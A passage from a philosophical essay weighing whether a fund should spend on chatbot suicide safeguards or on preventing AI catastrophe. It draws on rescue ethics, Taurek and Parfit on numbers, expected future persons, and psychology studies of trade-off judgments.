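The benefit McKie and Richardson describe is an effect of rescues, so an expected-value calculation can include it. Suppose the fund's 200 people were trapped miners whom the whole world was watching. Saving them instead of the 800 would give up 600 expected lives, worth $6 billion at Jones's figure of about $10 million each. To make up for this, the rescue would have to give each of the world's 8 billion people 75 cents' worth of reassurance, or $20 each if only 300 million people followed the story. That is possible. But the benefit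 depends partly on people not asking about the 800, because they might feel less reassured if they learned that saving the miners meant giving up 600 expected lives.

The rule of rescue also covers fewer people than critics of triage might hope. It doesn't apply to people who have already died, and safeguards for next year's users are prevention rather than rescue. The rule fits best when someone is in immediate danger and can still be helped, as when a user tells a chatbot that she plans to kill herself. It is therefore a good argument for detecting such conversations and paying people to respond to them, but it gives little guidance on the rest of a safety budget.

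### Treatment or prevention of HIV

Health agencies fighting HIV have had to choose between identified and statistical people. Physicians for Human Rights recounts that early in the pandemic many officials, including some at the World Health Organization, thought prevention much more cost-effective than treating people who already had the virus. In 2001 Andrew Natsios, the Bush administration's top foreign aid official, also wanted most of the money to go to prevention. His reason was that Africans could not manage the complicated drug schedules because they "have never seen a clock or a watch their entire lives."

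Natsios and the cost-effectiveness analysts supported the same ranking. An African patient could disagree with the analysts without thinking they had insulted her, but Natsios gave her good grounds for complaint on either reading of the expressive objection, because his reason was demeaning and anyone could see that it was.

The analysts' argument had a different weakness. In reply to two cost-effectiveness studies, the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF) argued that prices and resources are not fixed, and that treatment also helps prevention. It denied that the choice was one of "lives today over lives tomorrow". Drug prices then fell steeply, and researchers later showed that effective treatment stops people from passing on the virus sexually. With AI, too, investigating one user's death may reveal a fault that would have killed others.

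Antiretroviral drugs can also protect people who do not have HIV, which revived the dispute. In 2012 Macklin and Cowan, in *Given Financial Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs*, asked whether health programs should use scarce drugs this way. According to Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Exploring Ethics*, they concluded that it would be unethical to let patients with treatable AIDS get worse and possibly die so that others could have the drugs for prevention. In *TasP First, PrEP Alongside* (2026), IAPAC, an association of AIDS care providers, welcomes long-acting preventive drugs but warns that excitement about them "risks subtly rearranging our priorities".

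The IMF (2015) pointed out that stopping treatment raises a further moral problem, because cutting off patients who depend on it is an act that ends the lives of identifiable people, whereas failing to start it is an omission. A fund that has promised years of counseling to bereaved families faces a milder version of this problem. It may have had no duty to offer counseling in the first place, but it can't treat the families as new applicants each time it compares grants.

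### Frick's argument for the identified

Johann Frick, who contributed a chapter on HIV to Cohen, Daniels and Eyal's book, defends priority for identified people without appealing to what rescue expresses. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains and criticizes the theory behind this defense, a version of T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Contractualism holds that an act is right if it is justifiable to every individual. It compares people's claims one at a time and does not let many small claims add up to outweigh a large one. Frick measures each claim by how much the person, at the time of the decision, can expect to gain or lose.

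In one of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones will die unless others rescue him. The money for the rescue could instead make the mine safer for 100 other miners, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives in expectation. But Jones faces certain death without rescue, while the safety work would reduce each other miner's risk by only two percentage points. Frick therefore says to save Jones.

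Rüger replies that Jones wins because his danger is concentrated, not because anyone knows his name. In the example of the invented fund, even if the 200 chatbot deaths would fall at random among 500 million users, the chatbot option lowers each user's risk four times as much as the catastrophe option does. Users therefore have the strongest claims, although nobody can say which of them are in danger. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people show signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week. If all the deaths would fall among these people, preventing those deaths would lower each person's risk by about one in 6,000, and their claims would be far stronger.

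Frick's theory can thus favor the chatbot option even though it saves 600 fewer living people in expectation. With as many as 1,000 other miners, saving Jones would mean losing 20 lives in expectation, and Frick concedes that the theory "goes too far" if it always gives Jones priority. In such cases, he would also count overall well-being. Rüger complains that a theory loses much of its value if other principles have to be added whenever it gives the wrong answer. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly finds that comparing claims in advance explains many intuitions about prevention, but perhaps not all of them.

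Rüger's main counterexample has 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. A villain will shoot either at the one box with ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where thick glass will stop the bullets but the occupants will suffer minor permanent injuries. On a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, the injured would be at 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, then under Frick's theory you should save her. If the boxes are opaque and anyone might be in the weak one, each hostage has an expected level of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Under the theory, you should then let the person in the weak box die.

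Rüger can't see why painting over the glass should make such a difference. A defender could say that all 26 hostages would choose the same way before learning where they were, which is how the German commission on automated driving defended its rule about crashes. *Should We Wish Well to All?* (Hare 2016) also supports doing what is best in expectation for everybody, arguing that dealing with a group may consist of dealing with many individuals. But neither argument decides the fund's choice, because no option is best for everybody, since chatbot users gain more from one project and people who never use chatbots gain only from the other.

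The hostage case also suggests that a company could weaken its users' claims by not finding out who is in danger. If it never looks for signs of suicidal intent, then as far as anyone knows, each user's risk remains tiny. Frick partly guards against this by excusing ignorance only when there are justifiable limits on what a decision-maker can spend to find out. A company that could detect most users in danger at little cost would not have that excuse.

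### Expected persons

Some statistical people do not exist yet. *The Temporal Dimension in Environmental Law* points out that a law against a long-lasting chemical may save people who were not alive when it took effect. Few would say regulators should ignore them for that reason. Floris tries to explain how such people can have rights against the living now, and why their rights are weaker.

Floris imagines that people today could spend money on limiting climate change for those who will live in 2,000 years, but spend it on trivial benefits for themselves instead. A century later another generation solves the problem, and nobody in the distant future suffers. Floris thinks the first generation still wronged the distant people by ignoring their claims when it decided. If so, those people must already have had rights at the time, as "expected persons", meaning persons who are sufficiently likely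 to exist.

The story shows that the first generation behaved badly, but it is less clear whether they wronged anyone in particular. Someone who drives drunk through an empty village is reckless, but may not have wronged the residents who were away. Floris finds it compelling that the distant people were wronged, but a reader who doubts this has little reason to accept that they already had rights.

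Floris also compares the unborn with the dead, whose wishes people can respect although the dead no longer exist. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only existing people can have claims. But unlike the dead, an expected person who never comes into existence never has any wishes.

Today's choices also affect which individuals are born. If people in 2,000 years owe their existence to the selfish policy, it is hard to see how they can complain about it. Floris, following the philosopher Rahul Kumar, answers that people can owe respect to whoever comes to exist, without knowing or caring which individuals those will be. Similarly, a builder can owe a safe staircase to whoever lives in the house. This answer works well when there will be future people to whom respect is owed.

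Floris starts from the premise that something valuable only for the sake of another thing is less valuable than that thing. For example, the opportunity to educate poor children matters only because educating them matters, so educating them is worth more than having the opportunity. Likewise, being likely to become a person matters only because being a person matters. Floris concludes that living people have higher status than expected persons, and that living people's rights come first when equally weighty interests conflict.

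The premise is plausible for opportunities but harder to apply to people. Imagine two bombs in a nursery school. One will go off tomorrow, and the other in twenty years, when it will kill just as many children, none of them yet conceived. The only person who can reach the bombs has time to defuse just one. Floris's view appears to require her to save the children who are alive now. But Floris also says future people will have full status once they exist, and the second bomb's victims will exist when it kills them. It isn't obvious why their lower status today should decide whom she saves.

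Even if Floris is right, the ranking does not put chatbot users ahead of the 800, who are all alive and have full status. It also doesn't always put the living ahead of the unborn. Floris allows a serious interest of future people to outweigh a trivial interest of living ones, and does not say whether very many weaker rights could outweigh a few stronger ones.

### When the chance of existing falls

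Floris leaves open how status depends on the probability that someone will exist. Status might decrease gradually as the probability falls, or everyone above a threshold might have the same status.

A threshold would exclude whole generations. If the threshold were 50% and humanity faced a constant 1% risk of extinction per century, people living more than about 6,900 years from now would have no rights against us. If the risk were 10% per century, the cutoff would come after about 660 years. A generation that raised the risk of extinction would therefore have duties to fewer people.

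Gradual decline avoids the sharp cutoff but still rewards recklessness, because every increase in extinction risk weakens the claims of everyone who might be born later. It would also lead a fund to count the same doubt twice. If a group has a 10% chance of existing, an expected-value calculation already multiplies their interests by 0.1. Reducing their status to a tenth as well would leave them with 1% of full weight.

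Floris says that the morality of an action should not depend on unpredictable events beyond anyone's control. This principle covers bad luck, but people partly control the probability of extinction. One repair would be to base future people's status on how likely they would be to exist if the living behaved responsibly. A generation could not then escape its duties by carelessly making their existence less likely, though someone would have to define responsible behavior.

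Extinction is a harder case because the rights Floris mentions, such as rights to a sustainable environment and sufficient resources, concern how future people will live. A right to be born would be a different kind of right, and Floris does not argue for one. Yet nearly all the lives in the fund's larger estimate are those of people who would never exist if the catastrophe happened. The case for expected persons therefore supports sparing future people a damaged world much better than it supports ensuring that future people exist.

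### Insulting someone who cannot hear

Floris denies that future people have a present right against stigma, because only people who exist at the same time can stigmatize one another. One objection is that future generations might read that people today called them "parasites" and feel stigmatized. Floris replies that if the ancient Romans had systematically described people of the twenty-first century as undeserving beneficiaries of Roman institutions, it is not obvious that this would damage anyone's self-respect today.

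It probably would not, but the Romans have little power over how anyone lives now. Officials, by contrast, might bury toxic waste under a town and write in a memo that whoever lives there in a hundred years can't vote them out. Residents who fell ill and then found the memo would have good reason to feel insulted as well as injured, although the officials died before the residents were born.

Whether the officials wronged those residents before anyone read the memo depends on whether an insult has to be understood to count as one. Blackburn notes that "send a message" is ambiguous. In one sense, nobody has sent a message until the audience understands it. In the other, someone can send a message like a parcel, whether or not anyone opens it.

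If expressive wrongs require uptake, meaning that the person wronged must learn what was said, then expressive reasons favor the living over the unborn. But they also exclude the dead, as well as living victims who never hear what a board said about them. A contemptuous remark about Adam Raine could insult his parents but not him. If a dead user had no relatives, the remark would insult nobody, and few critics of triage would welcome the implication that a company could say what it liked about its most isolated victims.

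If contempt can wrong people who never learn of it, it can wrong the dead. Blackburn suggests that this harm might be a loss of status, or might lie in giving anyone who cares about the person a reason to protest. Both could apply to the unborn, since many people care about future generations. A board that ignored the unborn because "people who don't exist can't complain" would then insult them, just as it would insult bereaved parents by calling their children edge cases.

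A critic who wants to defend the dead therefore can't rule out insults to the unborn merely because the unborn can't hear them. But a board shows no contempt for anyone when it pays for chatbot safeguards because living people need help, or when it chooses the catastrophe project because it could save more people. Living victims have further reasons to object to an insult, because it can humiliate them or lower their standing among the people around them.

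The comparison between the dead and the unborn is also weakest for human extinction, where the fund's numbers are largest. The residents above the toxic waste will exist, and the memo is about them. But if a catastrophe ends humanity, a dismissive remark about future generations will turn out to have been about nobody. Someone could still object that the board cared too little about whether humanity had a future, but it would be hard to say whom the board had insulted.

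## What refusing to triage expresses

A dismissive remark about people who never come to exist may insult nobody. But 8 billion people are alive now, and a fund that declined even to consider their survival might well insult them. Defenders of triage turn this into a reply to their critics:

1. Money, time and attention are limited, so every way of using them helps some people and passes over others.
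2. Someone who refuses to compare the options will sometimes pass over more people than a comparison would have.
3. Passing those people over can express that they do not count, just as ranking them last can.

Elmore (2016), in *We are in triage every second of every day*, responds to a radio program about triage. In one story, an American-run hospital in Haiti was short of oxygen after an earthquake. Its triage nurses decided that Nathalie, a patient with heart failure who had lost her whole family, should get no more. They sent her to a local hospital, where she would probably die. The journalist Sheri Fink rode with her and remarked that the nurse who made the decision had never met her. Elmore objects that the program never mentioned the patients who got the oxygen. If Fink had met them, she would very likely not have wanted them to die either.

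Elmore extends the argument well beyond hospitals. People who spend money on home improvement could have spent it on neglected tropical diseases, so they too are deciding who lives, and "pretending there is no choice only makes our decisions worse."

Railton makes a similar point about respect in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). People who believe in strict moral constraints think respect forbids using others in certain ways. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think it means giving everyone's good an equal claim on us. They can be as appalled by someone who follows a rule instead of helping people as their opponents are by someone who manipulates people for a good cause.

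The third premise needs care because defenders of triage reject the same inference when critics make it. When a fund passes over 200 chatbot users to protect 800 other people, its managers insist that they think no less of the 200. Managers who pass over the 800 to protect the 200 can say the same. The reply therefore can't show that refusing to compare is an insult while comparing is not. It does show that anyone who treats being passed over as proof of contempt must find contempt in every allocation, including the one they prefer.

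### Taurek's coin toss

Some people refuse to decide by numbers out of respect for each person. In the main example of Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), six strangers will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Taurek would flip a coin, which gives everyone a 50% chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty others instead of five. He thinks the coin would "best express my equal concern and respect for each person", so his claim is partly about expression.

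Taurek denies that different people's losses add up. Anyone who calls five deaths worse than one has to say for whom they are worse. They aren't worse for David, the one person weighed against the five, and none of the five loses more because four others die too. Taurek does not think of people the way someone might think of valuable objects in a fire, saving five rather than one because together they are worth more to the rescuer. A person who loses an arm suffers a loss, as the *Pietà* would not, and Taurek is concerned with the loss to that person.

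Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he could use it to save himself without wronging the others. Taurek infers that anyone else who owned it could give it to David without wronging them, since it can't be wrong to care about David's life as much as David does.

Parfit rejects this inference in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). Most people think they may save their own arm rather than a stranger's life. That permission lets them favor themselves, and it doesn't follow that they may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Similarly, a bereaved father may give his savings to a chatbot safety campaign even if the money could save more lives elsewhere, but his permission doesn't extend to a board with no personal stake.

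Parfit also thinks losses add up in an ordinary sense. Fifty headaches can involve more suffering than one migraine, whether one person has them all or fifty people have one each. In the second case nobody feels the total, and Parfit never claimed that anyone did.

Taurek's view seems more natural when the harms differ in size, because many people would spare one person agony rather than spare any number of others a minor pain. Parfit suggests that these people may just want to help whoever would be worst off. He asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from blindness rather than save any number of blind people from arthritis. Someone who answers no is willing to add up smaller harms.

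Parfit grants that giving people equal chances has some value. With one stranger on each side, tossing a coin doesn't reduce the number of people saved. When the choice is between saving five people and saving one, he thinks the additional lives matter more than the fairness of a toss, which in any case only leaves more to luck. He writes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." In his view, saving the larger number already gives everyone equal weight.

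Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that the last step does not follow, and gives Taurek perhaps his best defense. Under majority rule, it doesn't matter which voters make up the majority, and under a unanimity rule, everyone has the same veto and it doesn't matter who uses it. Parfit's view resembles majority rule, while Taurek's resembles unanimity because on his view no group can outvote even one person who has as much to lose. Neither view gives anyone special treatment, so both treat people as equals. Muñoz still finds Taurek's view "extreme, bordering on incredible", but suspects that no argument from neutral premises can settle the dispute.

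If Muñoz is right, refusing to decide by numbers need not express that the people at risk don't matter. A board that tossed a coin for Taurek's reasons would have thought about everyone at risk and given them all a chance, but a board that funds whichever cause has the most moving testimony, and never asks whom else it could have helped, is guilty of the neglect Elmore describes. Taurek would not defend waste either. On Muñoz's reading, a rescuer who can easily save somebody must do so, and she may not let anyone die whom she could have saved without placing an extra burden on anybody.

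### The person who makes no difference

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon come closest to accusing Taurek of ignoring people. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett 2009) explains their argument with three patients. Alan needs all of a medicine, while Bob and Christine need half each. If Christine were not there, a rescuer may save either Alan or Bob. With Christine there, Taurek would still let the rescuer save either Alan or the other two.

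Scanlon thinks Christine could complain that the rescuer may decide as if she weren't there, which gives her life less significance than the others'. Bob's claim balances Alan's, so Christine's should break the tie. Scanlon sees no need for a lottery, even one weighted towards the larger group, because the rescuer has already taken full account of Alan's life.

Doggett replies that Christine does make a difference on Taurek's view, because a rescuer who saves Bob must save her too. Suppose Diane joins Bob and Christine. Kamm and Scanlon already wanted the rescuer to choose that side, so Diane changes only how many people the rescuer must save there. Yet nobody would accuse them of ignoring Diane. Anyone who insists that Christine must do more than Diane, by breaking the tie, is assuming that numbers count.

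Doggett's reply also creates a problem for defenders of triage who count the trillion future people, because those people outweigh the 200 chatbot users so heavily that the 200 make no difference to the result. If making no difference means being ignored, the fund ignores the 200. A defender who denies this can't also accuse Taurek of ignoring Christine.

Muñoz examines another of Kamm's arguments. Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Bob alone, because it is better for Christine and no worse for anyone else. Saving Bob alone is exactly as good as saving Alan alone. So saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Alan.

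Muñoz thinks Taurek can deny that saving Bob is exactly as good as saving Alan. The two may be "on a par", meaning neither is better but they are good in different ways, so one can't stand in for the other. This view should appeal to critics who dislike treating people as interchangeable, but it does not commit them to Taurek's conclusion. Even if saving one person's finger is on a par with saving another's, saving a third person's life is still better than either.

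### Dignity and the larger number

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Can't Kant Count?*, observes that consequentialists can easily explain why a rescuer should save the larger group. If each life has the same expected value, two lives have more value than one. The explanation is harder for Kantians who don't regard a person's worth as an amount.

David Cummiskey argues on Kantian grounds for saving more people. *Cummiskey's Kantian Consequentialism* (Dean 2009) summarizes his book *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996) as arguing that Kant's ideas about value, applied consistently, lead to consequentialist principles. *David Cummiskey, Kantian Consequentialism* (Weinstock 2000) quotes a passage in which he asks how concern for the value of rational beings could lead anyone to accept greater losses of them.

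In *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, Cummiskey (2011) applies Kant's test of acting only on principles that everyone could follow. Making false promises fails the test, because nobody would believe promises if everyone made false ones. Cummiskey thinks a principle of doing the most good passes, because more good would result if everyone followed it. Kant also held that everyone must make other people's happiness one of their goals. He thought strict duties limit what people may do to promote it, but Cummiskey replies that Kantians must argue for this limit, not assume it.

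Dean objects that Cummiskey relies on an idea of value that isn't Kant's, because it lets people identify what is valuable before asking what a rational agent would choose. Bader's view that dignity is a status raises a similar doubt. But the fund's board is only deciding which strangers to protect, so it doesn't need the most troubling part of Cummiskey's theory, which would sometimes require people to sacrifice an innocent person to save more people. A critic who invokes dignity against choosing the 800 has to explain what dignity gives the 200 that it doesn't give the 800.

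### Small chances and people not yet born

In all these examples, the rescuer is certain to save whichever side she chooses, and everyone involved already exists. The fund's catastrophe project, however, is unlikely to succeed, and most of the people counted in its larger estimate are not yet born.

Suppose that only living people count. In one case out of ten million, the project saves 8 billion people, and Kamm and Scanlon's method of balancing claims overwhelmingly favors it. In the other 9,999,999 cases, it saves nobody, and the method favors the 200. Balancing gives a clear answer in each case but no way to combine the answers. Expected value combines them by weighting each outcome by its probability. But someone can agree that each person counts for one and still deny that a one-in-ten-million chance of saving ten million people is as good as saving one for certain.

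Taurek's discussion of shared resources is more helpful. A Coast Guard captain has the only ship near a volcanic island, with many people waiting at the north end and a few at the south. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north. Like the German commission on automated driving, he bases that duty on what people could agree to before knowing where they would be. But if the islanders bought the ship together, those who already lived in the south would see that they were paying the same for less protection. They might demand lower payments or some other benefit to compensate.

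Chatbot users are like the southerners, because the catastrophe project protects them less than the chatbot project would. People who didn't know whether they would use chatbots could agree on the catastrophe project, but people who already use them could ask for something in return. Véronique Munoz-Dardé similarly argues that social policy should depend on what each person can reasonably claim from others, not on numbers alone.

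Most arguments for counting do not extend to people who may never exist. If they never exist, Taurek's question of whom the outcome is worse for has no obvious answer. Christine can complain that a rescuer ignored her, but someone who is never conceived cannot. Parfit argues for saving the larger number from equal harm, but it is doubtful that never existing harms anyone.

Cummiskey's argument may still apply, but Weinstock treats this as a difficulty. If all that matters is that as many rational beings exist as possible, creating two new people would justify sacrificing someone just as well as saving two existing people would. Cummiskey wants to count only effects on particular people, a restriction Weinstock finds ad hoc. The charge that refusing to triage ignores people is therefore much more convincing on behalf of the 800 than on behalf of the 100,000.

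### How critics can answer

One answer is that an announced ranking differs from neglect that nobody notices. If a board announces that chatbot deaths come second, the bereaved hear it, and so does everyone who deals with them. A board that has never thought about catastrophes sends no such message, and it hasn't placed any group below the rest, because a catastrophe threatens everyone, including the families of chatbot victims.

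The difference is a reason to be careful about announcing comparisons, not to avoid making them. A board that compared the projects in secret would pass over the same people, who would be unable to object. Neglect also isn't innocent just because it goes unnoticed. The teenagers in Anderson and Pildes's example disregard their neighbors by not thinking about them.

The answer also works less well for other uses of the money, such as bednets, which would save far more living people than either project. Malaria kills mostly young children in Africa, so a board that never considered it would be overlooking a recognizable group that richer countries have often overlooked. Bednets therefore give defenders of triage a better example of an insulting refusal than the catastrophe project does.

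Critics can also answer that whoever caused a harm owes its victims something that strangers do not. Both sides of the debate about numbers accept this. Taurek's conclusion applies only "special obligations apart". If five people have a contract for the drug, its owner must deliver it even if he would prefer to save a friend. Parfit allows that people may have to honor contracts and military duties even at great personal sacrifice. An AI company can't refuse to answer a dead user's parents on the grounds that its money could save more lives elsewhere, any more than a debtor can refuse to repay a loan because a charity needs the money more.

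Under this answer, the families keep their claim to an explanation and a remedy. But it doesn't determine how the company should divide its safety budget, because a developer may also owe protection to the possible victims of a catastrophe.

Another objection is that triage treats the budget as fixed. A reader of Elmore's essay pointed out that Nathalie survived the crisis without extra oxygen because a doctor at the local hospital drained the fluid from her lungs. The reader argued that triaging too soon discourages doctors from finding such solutions, which could save other patients later. Elmore replied that there isn't always a solution that leaves nobody worse off, and that people who have to choose can't avoid the choice by saying that there should have been no scarcity.

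Nathalie's case is weak evidence against triage, since the doctor presumably tried another method because he had no oxygen to give her. But the objection is a good one against anyone who controls the size of the budget. A fund's board may really have only $100 million this year. A company that decides how much of its revenue to spend on safety can't cite scarcity in the same way, and critics can ask what it bought instead. Elmore answers people who refuse to choose between patients, but doesn't address why the hospital has so little oxygen.

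### What a compromise costs

A board could try to avoid choosing by funding part of each project. If only living people count and results are proportional to spending, each $1 million the board moves from the catastrophe project to the chatbot project prevents two deaths but gives up eight expected lives.

| Use of the $100 million | Expected lives saved | Expected lives forgone |
|---|---|---|
| All on the catastrophe | 800 | 0 |
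| $10 million on chatbots, the rest on the catastrophe | 740 | 60 |
| $20 million on chatbots, or a lottery that gives them a 20% chance of the whole sum | 680 | 120 |
| An even split, or a coin toss for the whole sum | 500 | 300 |
| All on chatbots | 200 | 600 |

In nearly every case the catastrophe project would have made no difference, so an even split would save 100 people without making anyone worse off. An even split would also sacrifice less expected value if the first dollars spent on each project did the most good.

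Even so, 300 expected lives is a lot to give up for a gesture. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks that numbers count but that a coin toss can be worth more than saving the larger group when the groups are almost equal, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001. Groups of 800 and 200 are far too unequal for that exception to apply.

An even split also may not show equal concern for people. It treats two projects equally, but one would protect 8 billion people and the other 500 million. If the board added a third project on biased hiring software, each share would fall to a third, although nobody's needs had changed. A board that chose an even split because it judged the loss of 300 lives acceptable would still be comparing lives, which is what the dignitary objection condemns. To meet that objection, the board would need a reason for the split that doesn't depend on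 weighing one group against the other.

A reserved budget can have such a reason. Like Taurek's southerners, people who can see that a policy will keep passing them over may fairly ask for something in return. On this view, a reserve of $10 million is part of the terms on which chatbot users could accept the board's general policy, and it shows that the board needs to justify the policy to them. The reserve changes what people receive as well as what the board tells them. The argument is stronger for public money, in which everyone has a share, than for a private fund. It also doesn't settle how large the reserve should be, and a board that set the size by calculating how many deaths it could accept would again be comparing lives.

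Acknowledgment requires far fewer resources. Like the token compensation that Anderson and Pildes discuss, it can recognize an injury without making up for it. If the families object that a company has never admitted what its chatbot did, an honest admission answers them. But if they object that the company still puts their children's safety last, an apology only softens how the company expresses that priority, and it may make matters worse by showing that the company understood the danger.

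Victims' participation can answer the expressive objection if, as in accountability for reasonableness, it can change the decision. Board members are among the people a catastrophe would kill, so they already share those people's interests. But they may never have met anyone whose child died after using a chatbot, so hearing from such parents can correct an imbalance in what the board knows. It can also create an imbalance, because nobody can invite the particular people next year's safeguards would save.

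Participants can also have too much power. If every affected group had a veto, the board might approve nothing and give up the chance to save an expected 800 lives. Muñoz mentions a similar objection to unanimity rules, that they favor the status quo.

The board could instead let bereaved families decide how to spend the $10 million reserve, and keep the other $90 million where it expects to save the most lives. The families would have real control over something, but they would also have to set priorities. Spending the whole reserve on safeguards would prevent 20 deaths. Spending $2 million of it to investigate 20 past deaths, at $100,000 each, would leave enough to prevent only 16. Parents who chose the investigations would be giving up four strangers' lives for answers about their own children, and few people would conclude that they thought the strangers did not matter.

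## How people read trade-offs between present and future lives

The claim that observers would excuse the parents is only a prediction, but psychologists have tested how people react to similar choices. Their results are mainly relevant to the second premise of the expressive objection, that a public ranking expresses the attitude that present victims matter less. Experiments can show how people interpret a decision, but they can't settle its public meaning, because a majority can miss an insult or see one that isn't there. They also can't establish the third premise, that acting on a bad attitude wrongs someone.

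### Weighing a life against money

In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi asked nearly 500 people eligible for jury service to judge a car company that had left out a safety improvement, with fatal results. Some read that the company had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save. These mock jurors tended to award higher punitive damages than the others, even if the company had put a high value on each life. A higher value seemed to increase the damages, probably because it gave jurors a larger number to start from.

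The jurors may have punished companies for how they reasoned about lives, which would support the second premise. But they may instead have punished them for going ahead despite knowing the danger, since a company that has calculated how many people will die can't claim it didn't know. The study also concerns a company saving money, whereas a fund that picks the larger number of lives has nothing to gain. It applies more directly to an AI developer that calculates what it would cost to fix its chatbot. If juries punish developers for making that calculation, their lawyers will advise them not to make it, which is unlikely to make anyone safer.

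The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared the two kinds of trade-off in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). Participants read about a hospital administrator who could save Johnny, a five-year-old in need of a liver transplant. In one version, the transplant would cost $1 million, which the hospital could otherwise spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. In the other, a second sick boy also needed the only available liver.

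When administrators had to choose between saving Johnny and keeping the money, participants were outraged by one who kept the money. They also thought less of an administrator who saved Johnny after long deliberation than of one who saved him at once, as if even considering the money were a fault. When the choice was which of two boys to save, participants thought better of an administrator who deliberated for a long time.

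People in this experiment did read some trade-offs as a sign of bad character, but they were offended by weighing a life against money. The distinction between money and lives is less firm than it looks, because money can buy better equipment and better doctors, which also save lives. If the story had mentioned the patients who would benefit, participants might well have seen a painful choice between patients. A fund's board can honestly describe its decision that way, but a company can use the same language to disguise a choice between safety and revenue, so a critic should ask where the money went.

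Tetlock's result also suggests that a board that visibly struggles over its decision will seem more respectful than one that presents favoring the larger number as an easy choice. This fits the earlier argument about regret and has the same weakness, because a board can fake the struggle.

### Distrust of people who count

Psychologists have more often studied whether people trust someone who judges actions by their results. Such a person might accept harming somebody to save a larger number, or helping a larger number of strangers instead of someone close. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) treated these separately in *The costs of being consequentialist*, which reports four studies with 2,086 participants in total.

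In the second study, 953 Americans each read one of four dilemmas and then learned what another person had said about it. Two dilemmas were about whether to kill one person to save several, for example by pushing a large man in front of a runaway trolley. The other two were about whether a woman should help a relative or do more good for strangers. In one, she could spend $500 on her grandson's car repair or give it to a charity that vaccinates children against polio. In the other, she could look after her mother or help build houses. Participants rated the person who had answered on scales from 1 to 7. They also decided how much of 30 cents to entrust to that person, knowing that the sum would double and that the person could choose how much to return.

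| Average rating | Would not kill one to save more | Would kill one to save more | Would help the relative | Would help more strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 5.55 | 4.37 | 5.10 | 5.04 |
| Loyalty | 5.54 | 4.19 | 5.95 | 4.50 |
| Suitability as a friend | 5.59 | 4.31 | 5.39 | 4.78 |
| Suitability as a political leader | 4.33 | 3.97 | 4.08 | 4.46 |
| Cents entrusted, out of 30 | 20.1 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.6 |

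Participants responded less favorably on every measure to people who would kill one person to save more. They saw people who would help more strangers as disloyal and as worse friends, but thought them just as moral, trusted them with as much money, and slightly preferred them as political leaders. An earlier, smaller study of 192 people found the same preference for them as political leaders.

A board that allocates money among strangers resembles the political leader much more than the friend. If these results carry over, most observers would not think worse of the board for choosing to help the larger number of people. They would be more likely to think worse of a company that exposes its users to a faulty product so that later users will be safer, because the company more closely resembles someone who harms a few people to help many.

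The results may not carry over completely. In the story, sending the money elsewhere left the grandson without a car repair but caused no deaths. The participants were also onlookers with nothing at stake. A rating of someone's morality is only indirect evidence of how that person seems to regard the people they pass over. A participant could think the grandmother was a good woman and still suspect she did not care much for her grandson.

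Even the distrust of people who would kill one person to save more depends on who is judging. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, varied features of the dilemma, such as whether the harm was fatal and whether it came about through action or inaction. These features affected trust somewhat, but participants' own moral preferences affected it much more. Participants trusted people who shared their view on whether to sacrifice people for better results. In the study by Everett and colleagues, 69% of participants rejected the sacrifice, so average trust would favor people who rejected it even if participants simply preferred those who agreed with them.

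This is awkward for both sides of the triage dispute. Critics may see contempt in a calculation partly because the moral theory behind it is unfamiliar to them, while defenders may see only good sense because they are used to the theory.

First impressions can also be wrong. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* describes people who refuse such sacrifices as seeming warm, and those who accept them as seeming competent. But according to *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, people who refused a sacrifice seemed more trustworthy than those who accepted it, but were no more trustworthy in a game where they could return or keep another player's money. A cool, numerical announcement may similarly make a board seem indifferent to the bereaved when it isn't. The board may still be answerable for that impression on the wide reading of the expressive objection,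 but the impression proves very little on the strict reading, which is about the board's reasons.

### Whether concern for the future crowds out the present

Some critics claim that people who favor the long term care less about those already alive. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, tested this in six studies with 4,032 participants, nearly all recruited online in the United States. A questionnaire measured how strongly participants agreed that the welfare of future generations matters and that action today can protect it. Those who scored at least 75 out of 100 for people living 1,000 years from now, and no lower for more distant periods, counted as longtermists. About a quarter of the participants qualified.

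Participants then sorted people, animals and other things into circles of moral concern, scored from 0 for no concern to 3 for the innermost circle. In the first study, longtermists gave present entities an average of 1.73 and other participants gave them 1.55. The gap was much wider for people living 100,000 years from now, whom longtermists scored at 1.35 and other participants at 0.59.

Across all six studies, longtermists showed more concern than other participants, by 0.37 standard deviations for present entities and 0.77 for future ones. If you picked a longtermist and another participant at random, the longtermist would show more concern for present entities about 60% of the time. In one study, the difference for present entities was not significant, although the longtermists' average was still higher.

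The finding counts against inferring contempt for living people from longtermist beliefs alone, but it is weaker than it sounds. "Present entities" included dolphins, fish and apple trees as well as people, although longtermists also showed more concern for groups of people whom others tend to exclude. A respondent can put everyone in the inner circle on a questionnaire, but a fund with $100 million cannot help everyone. Syropoulos and colleagues point out that they never asked anyone to make a trade-off, and that people with strong longtermist beliefs might still put the future first if they had to choose.

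These respondents were members of the public who agreed with some statements about the future. Few are likely to belong to the longtermist movement, and they were not the people who set priorities for AI. A critic of a particular board or chief executive needs evidence about that board or executive.

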